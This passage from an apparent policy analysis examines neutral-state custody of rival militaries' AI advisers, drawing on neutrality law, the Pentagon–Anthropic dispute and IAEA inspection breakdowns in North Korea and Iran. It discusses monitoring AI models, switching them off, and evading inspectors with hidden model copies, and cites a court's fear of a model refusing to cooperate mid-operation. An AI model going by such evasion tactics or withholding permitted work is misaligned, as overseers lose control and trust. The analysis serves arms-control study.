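C could avoid most of the legal problem by using that right to switch off both advisers when war began, because the law of neutrality applies only during an armed conflict between states. C could still host them through years of peace and a crisis. An escalation adviser is most useful before a war, when officers are deciding whether to fight.

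Someone would have to decide when a war had started. If two warships exchanged fire for an hour and then withdrew, C might not know whether that counted, and Cordey and Kohler list this threshold as an open question. A would also expect to lose the hosted adviser after the first shots, so it would have another reason to keep a copy at home and have its officers practise with it.

Article 11 requires a neutral state to intern belligerent troops that it receives on its territory. If A and B had sent soldiers to guard the hall, C might have to detain them until the war ended. A and B could reduce this risk by sending civilians, as the United States did in the Sinai.

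### What immunity can protect

C could promise not to enter the hall. Luxembourg made Estonia such a promise in a 2017 agreement on what Estonia calls a data embassy. Estonia stores copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre so that it can keep governing if an attack destroys its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the centre without permission, and they may not search or seize the equipment or data. The terms resemble those for an ordinary embassy, but the two countries needed a separate agreement because the main treaty on diplomatic relations covers only diplomatic missions.

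The same terms would protect A if a judge in C ordered the police to open A's racks, but they would not stop a government willing to violate them. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and their government soon approved the seizure. In May 1980 the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but they remained captive until January 1981.

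C could cut the electricity without entering the hall. Suppose each of A's 5,000 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the hall needs 7.5 megawatts. Diesel generators use roughly 0.27 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour, or about 49,000 litres a day for the hall. To last a month, A would have to store nearly 1.5 million litres, about 40 road tankers' worth. C could also disconnect the data cable, and generators would not restore that connection.

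Immunity could make a power cut more likely. If C has promised to stay out of the hall but must also stop the machine inside from serving A's forces, it can do both only by cutting the power or the cable. The agreement would therefore need to specify when C may do this. A and B could also put both advisers on the same power supply and the same cable, so that C could not cut off just one state's adviser to extract favours from that state.

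Estonia's arrangement is much less demanding than A's would be. Estonia keeps its main systems at home, so losing the copies in Luxembourg would do little immediate harm. Both countries also belong to NATO, so Luxembourg would be an ally in the war Estonia fears most, and the arrangement does not show how a neutral host would behave.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

No state has hosted a rival's military AI in wartime, but private suppliers have had to decide whether to keep serving armed forces in a conflict. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was reportedly in the Netherlands.

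Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's data. The Israeli military had defended its work with technology companies as legally supervised, and an Israeli official said the cut-off would not harm its operations.

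The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Microsoft could withdraw its services, but it had little leverage over a customer that could copy its files and leave. C would be in a similar position with A's model, since A has a copy. But A could not take the guards and the inspection record with it, so it would lose B's confidence if it left.

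Microsoft decided this without an order from the Dutch government. A host state would have to control its companies more closely. Article 9 requires a neutral state to make the private owners of cables and radio equipment treat both belligerents alike. If that duty extends to data centres, C could not let a company cut off A for moral reasons while still serving B.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

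The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the background to a more direct clash. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

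On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to exclude it from military supply chains as a security risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to serve without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out.

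The Pentagon argued that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He also claimed that the company had wanted officials to call it in real time to request exceptions to its two limits. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Its limits existed only in the contract. The company gave evidence, which the Pentagon did not rebut, that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, Anthropic could not access, change or shut it down, or see what officers asked it.

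The courts have divided. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority, unlike the dissenting judge, did not require malicious intent by the supplier. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched the model again.

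On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported in September that the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other models.

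The most worrying detail for a treaty host is that the Pentagon rejected written conditions from Anthropic, an American company that had no switch or other technical means to enforce them. It would probably object more strongly to a foreign government that could cut the power. The appeals court's reasoning creates another difficulty, because the majority considered a model that may hold back in an operation a reasonable security concern. A disclosed adviser that recommends a strike only under listed conditions also holds back, and B's whole purpose is to confirm that it does.

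But Anthropic asked the United States to accept limits without offering limits on a rival in return. A would have chosen the conditions on its own adviser, and would get a check on B's adviser in exchange. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers and threaten Anthropic with American law. A would need B's agreement to change hosts, and its domestic laws would not bind C, though a powerful state can put pressure on a small one in other ways. The dispute is therefore good evidence that armed forces dislike outside conditions, but we can infer little from it about what they would accept in a bargain with an enemy.

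### Would hosting make the neutral state a target?

Neutral territory is normally off limits to both sides. But if C is unwilling or unable to stop A from using its territory for hostile operations, B may be entitled to act there in self-defence. Cordey and Kohler explain that C would then have to tolerate B's action. If A's use of its racks breaks the 1907 rules and C leaves them running, B has a possible legal excuse for an attack. B's earlier consent would weaken that excuse for as long as B stayed in the agreement.

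The danger is real. Iran struck AWS data centres in the Gulf and partly justified the strikes by pointing to American military customers. But Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also host American forces, so the strikes do not show how a belligerent would treat a country with a long record of neutrality. C would be wise to keep the advisers well away from the computers that its banks and hospitals use.

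A cyberattack on the centre could also spread to those computers. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research organisation, reports that France wants belligerents to avoid harming digital infrastructure in neutral states, and that Switzerland and Romania take similar positions. The Tallinn experts agreed that an attack with foreseeable side effects on neutral territory may break the law of neutrality. B would therefore risk breaking that law by attacking the centre, though it might accept the risk if it were fighting for its survival.

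B might hesitate to bomb a building that also contained its own adviser, unless it had a copy at home. But B could more easily put pressure on C. Early in the First World War, Britain cut Germany's only transatlantic cable, and neutral Sweden began sending German messages to America, adding its own code on top of the German one. The messages still had to pass through Britain, and when the British noticed, they protested and slowed down all of Sweden's telegraph traffic. Sweden switched to a more complicated route, which Britain also discovered but tolerated. B could likewise delay C's trade or communications until C shut down A's adviser.

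C's citizens might also be at risk. Under Article 17, neutral citizens lose the protection of neutrality if they act in favour of a belligerent. Article 18 makes an exception for people who only provide supplies, but a technician who repaired A's racks during the war might not qualify.

Hosting the centre could raise C's risk of being attacked even if it made war between A and B less likely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without the centre, the chance of war is 1% a year, and that in a war there is a 5% chance that someone attacks C. C's yearly risk of attack is then 0.05%. If the centre cuts the chance of war to 0.8% a year but raises the chance of an attack on C during a war to 30%, C's yearly risk rises to 0.24%, nearly five times as high. To leave C no worse off on this measure, the centre would have to cut the chance of war to about 0.17% a year.

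C might accept some extra risk, because a war between A and B could ruin its economy even if nobody attacked it. But C would do better to insist that the centre close as soon as fighting started. If both sides believed the advisers were off, the chance of an attack on C during a war might fall back to 5%. C's yearly risk would then be 0.04%, slightly lower than if it had never hosted the machines.

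## What happens if one side leaves the agreement?

A neutral host could end custody by closing its data centre, and A or B could end it by withdrawing. If A orders B's inspectors out of the hall, they cannot make A keep running the disclosed model. They can only warn B that they can no longer see the racks, and B must then act on the warning. North Korea has twice ordered IAEA inspectors out, and Iran has gradually restricted their access since 2021.

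### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for new power reactors and fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site for the next eight years to verify the freeze. In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries.

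On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day it cut those on a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. By 24 December it had also removed the seals at the plant that could extract the plutonium. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

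The inspectors watched North Korean officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. According to the IAEA, the inspectors brought back the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras. The agency therefore had a good record up to the day North Korea broke the seals, but afterwards it could not verify that the plutonium was still in the pond.

Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that North Korea could extract the plutonium within weeks. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* shows how slowly other states responded. North Korea declared that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 January 2003, although the treaty requires three months' notice. The UN Security Council expressed "concern" in April, but imposed sanctions only after North Korea reported a nuclear test on 9 October 2006, almost four years after cutting the first seal. Inspectors had detected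 the breach at once, so better seals or cameras would not have helped.

The inspectors returned under a new deal in July 2007 and sealed the site again. On 14 April 2009 North Korea ended all cooperation and ordered them to leave. This time the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves, and they left two days after the order, according to the IAEA (2009). They have had no access since. In April 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had a few dozen warheads and reported a rapid increase in activity at the Yongbyon reactor, according to Euronews (2026).

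The freeze did keep the known plutonium under watch for eight years, which was an achievement. A and B could reasonably hope for something similar from custody as long as both wanted the agreement to last.

### Iran, from 2021 to today

Iran has shown that a state can stop cooperating without formally leaving. In 2021 it let IAEA cameras at some sites keep running but withheld the recordings while it negotiated over American sanctions. According to Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that September that the lack of access to monitoring equipment was seriously compromising its continuity of knowledge. A deal that month to restore access broke down over a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. The Jerusalem Post quotes Grossi as complaining in November that the agency could not finish restoring its surveillance without access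 to the workshop.

A could copy this tactic by leaving the seals in place and letting the boundary device send fingerprints, but refusing to bring the full records to the checking centre until B made some concession. The fingerprints would not stop A from destroying the records in the meantime. The agreement would need a deadline after which failing to deliver the records counted as leaving.

In June 2025 the IAEA lost far more, this time because of a war. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the agency's latest report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which describes what happened. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president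 signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

By February 2026, inspectors had returned at least once to each of Iran's undamaged nuclear sites except a power plant under construction, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A second war began on 28 February, with more strikes on nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* mentions only one later visit, to the Bushehr power plant in September. The UN nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month.

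Most importantly, the agency has lost track of a stock of highly enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025 (bombs typically need about 90%). It no longer knows how much is left, in what form or where. It also cannot locate a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any.

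Iran and the agency disagree about who caused the loss. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board in November that the attacks had caused it, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. His case is strong for the uranium at the bombed sites, but Iran had already restricted monitoring in 2021 and is now refusing to let inspectors back. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that a deputy foreign minister said in November that Iran would not open the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

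Before bombing A's hall, B should consider that the attack would destroy the only copy of the adviser B can check, and that A might carry on with a copy B cannot check.

If B's inspectors later returned, they could learn only part of what they had missed. Nuclear inspectors can measure a stock of uranium again, but they may never learn what happened to it while they were away. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that the IAEA could not check its claim that the fuel was the original load. B's inspectors could recheck the weights within hours. But if the boundary device had been off, they could not find out which model had answered A's officers in the meantime, and they would have to treat every chip as suspect.

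### A month or eighty seconds

The IAEA wants to detect a diversion before a state can make a bomb from the missing material. Its target is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The targets differ because some materials need much more processing than others.

A side that leaves the agreement needs almost no time to switch to another model. If the replacement is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits, a link carrying 100 gigabits a second can load it in 80 seconds. The IAEA's shortest target for detecting diversion of nuclear material is one month, about 32,000 times as long. If the replacement is already running elsewhere, the departing side only needs to redirect its officers' questions to it.

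B's warning is useful if

D + R < S + G

where D is the time B takes to detect the change, R is the time it takes to respond, S is the time A takes to replace the model, and G is the further time A needs to gain from it. In North Korea D was practically zero and S + G was at least several weeks, but other states had no effective response ready.

For A and B, S is so short that nearly everything depends on G. The table assumes that B needs 30 minutes to put its forces on alert.

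| A's plan | How B finds out | Detection and response | Replacement and gain | Is the warning in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack six hours after the change | All-clear messages stop | About 30 minutes | About 6 hours | Yes |
| Act on the new model's advice within 15 minutes | All-clear messages stop | About 30 minutes | About 16 minutes | No |
| Attack six hours after the change | Monthly seal check | Up to a month | About 6 hours | Rarely |
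| Use a more aggressive adviser for a year | Monthly seal check | Up to a month | A year | Yes |

B cannot force A to reload the disclosed model within 30 minutes. It can instead stop relying on the listed conditions and prepare for a wider range of actions by A. It could move aircraft away from their usual bases or ask A's leaders for an explanation.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes a similar point about limits on training AI. If monitors detect a forbidden model only after its owner has trained and copied it, he writes, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". He wants states to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what will follow, with penalties that increase by stages and a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity. He also points out that a state expecting a decisive advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival. A government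 seriously planning a surprise attack would probably refuse custody or leave early, and B could learn something from either decision.

A response planned in advance could be dangerous if the alarm is false. Suppose the line carrying the all-clear messages fails by accident four times a year, while A leaves the agreement once in 50 years. B would see 200 accidental alarms for each real one, so an alarm with no other evidence would have about a 0.5% chance of being real. That chance would be higher in a crisis, but B still shouldn't attack just because the messages have stopped. Even moving aircraft could make A think B was preparing to strike. B should start with steps it can easily reverse, such as a telephone call and a joint inspection within the hour.

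A might also have a harmless reason to leave, such as wanting a new adviser that it isn't willing to disclose. The agreement could require 90 days' notice, with the guards staying in place until the notice period ends. North Korea ignored its notice period, but the requirement would give an honest state a way to leave without looking as if it were about to attack.

### Hardware as a hostage

Harack and colleagues argue that hardware in neutral hands would give A a reason to stay, because A would lose it by leaving. A stays if

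gain from leaving < value of the hardware lost + cost of retaliation

Losing hardware could deter an attack in the earlier example of the commitment problem. A and B were dividing stakes worth 100 points, and a surprise attack was worth 55 to the attacker. That figure already accounts for the damage of war, so retaliation is not subtracted separately. An even split gives each side 50 points, so either would gain 5 by attacking. But if A also lost hardware worth 6 points by attacking, the attack would be worth only 49, and A would do better to keep the settlement.

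But A's racks are unlikely to be worth 6% of everything at stake in a war. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 5,000 chips would cost $200 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of fighting a major power. The racks would be a useful hostage only if A badly needed the AI they ran and could not quickly replace them.

A secret copy at home would remove most of that need. A already has the weights, and a few server racks could probably handle 30 questions a week. If the copy could do a share s of the adviser's work, A would lose only 6 × (1 − s) points by leaving. If s were 0.9, A would lose 0.6 points and the attack would be worth 54.4, so A would again gain by attacking. In this example, the threat of losing the adviser no longer deters A once the copy can do more than a sixth of the work.

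B might not find those racks. In his review of nuclear inspections, Baker notes that an early IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes involved all ended or were discovered before they produced a weapon. An enrichment plant is much easier to find than a few racks of servers. B would have to assume that A had a copy and that the guarded racks gave B little leverage over A.

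The argument works better for AI computing as a whole, which is what Harack and colleagues had in mind. If A had moved half of its AI chips to neutral territory, it would need too many replacements to hide in a basement. Losing the original chips could set back its industry and research for years, especially if advanced chips were scarce.

If B got A's chips when A left, B would have a reason to provoke A into leaving or to accuse it of having already left. States often disagree about who broke an agreement first. North Korea justified ending its freeze by pointing to the suspended oil deliveries, while the United States said that North Korea had already broken the deal with its enrichment programme. It would be safer for the host to lock up or scrap the chips than to give them to B.

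If B issued the digital licences for A's racks, B could hold the racks hostage while they stayed on A's territory. Harack and colleagues suggest that A might easily get around a simple lock on a rack, but that a well-designed check inside each chip could be extremely hard to defeat. They compare such licences to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts being vulnerable to the other. The comparison holds if B can still refuse to renew A's licence after A attacks, so B would have to protect its licensing computers.

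The length of the licence matters too. A weekly licence could let A keep using the racks for up to seven days after leaving, which might be enough for the opening of a war. With an hourly licence, the racks would stop within an hour, but they would also stop if the line between A and B failed for an hour. No licence would affect a secret copy running on ordinary chips.

### Who can switch it off?

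A shared centre discourages attack because the attacker would lose its own hardware there, but the power to shut down a rival's hardware makes attacking more attractive. Suppose A and B share a neutral centre and A can shut down B's adviser just as A attacks. If the confusion raises A's chance of winning from 65% to 68%, the attack is worth 68 − 10 = 58. Losing its own hardware reduces this to 52, which is still more than the 50 A gets from the settlement. If A couldn't shut down B's adviser, the attack would be worth only 49, and the centre would prevent the war.

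Fear, like greed, could lead a side to leave the agreement. Baker warns that weak monitoring gives states a reason to break an agreement first because they expect the other side to. If A thought B was about to shut down A's adviser, A would want to move its officers to a copy at home. B would see the officers' questions stop and might conclude that A was leaving.

Each side might want the right to wipe the centre's memory to protect its secrets, but this right would give B another way to cut off A's officers. The right does little harm in a centre that only checks records, because A can keep the originals at home. In a centre that runs the adviser, A could also abuse the right by wiping the racks to destroy evidence of a changed model and claiming it had feared an attack.

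A and B could narrow the right so that each can wipe only its own machines. A's racks could store everything encrypted, so that A could make it all unreadable by destroying the key. B could treat an unexplained wipe as A leaving the agreement.

Putting all the hardware in one known place also makes it easy to destroy, whatever rights the guards have. States respond to such threats by hiding things. Eslami said in November that Iran built its nuclear sites underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attacks. A's equivalent would be the hidden containers described earlier, but they would be useless as a hostage.

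Hardware held as a hostage has to be easy to seize, which conflicts with the need to protect a wartime adviser from seizure. A and B could get around this by treating development and inference differently, as in the containers proposal. They could put some of their training hardware in neutral hands and keep their advisers at home. A would then lose its future models if it left, but B would gain little on the first day of a war by seizing the training hardware.

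The advisers themselves would then need guards who can only watch. The table compares that arrangement with one where the guards can also stop the machine.

| Situation | Guards can only watch | Guards can stop the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves | A keeps its adviser, and B gets a warning | A loses the guarded adviser, and B gets a warning |
| B plans an attack | B cannot use the guards to disable A's adviser | B may be able to disable A's adviser first |
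| The line to B fails | The adviser keeps working | The adviser may stop |
| A considers a secret copy | A needs one only to deceive B | A also needs one in case the guards stop the machine |

The last row is the strongest argument for guards who only watch. A switch would give even an honest A a reason to keep a copy out of B's reach, and the switch would then have little effect. Guards who only watch would give B less power over A, but A would have less reason to hide anything from them.

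A and B could still agree on a slow switch. To use it, B might have to announce publicly that it wanted to stop A's adviser and then wait 72 hours while both sides inspected the racks. The announcement would warn A, so B could not use the switch in a surprise attack. It also would not prevent a surprise attack by A, since the fighting would start long before the 72 hours were over. The switch could help with slower disputes, such as A withholding its records for months, where B would otherwise have to choose between tolerating the breach and leaving the agreement.
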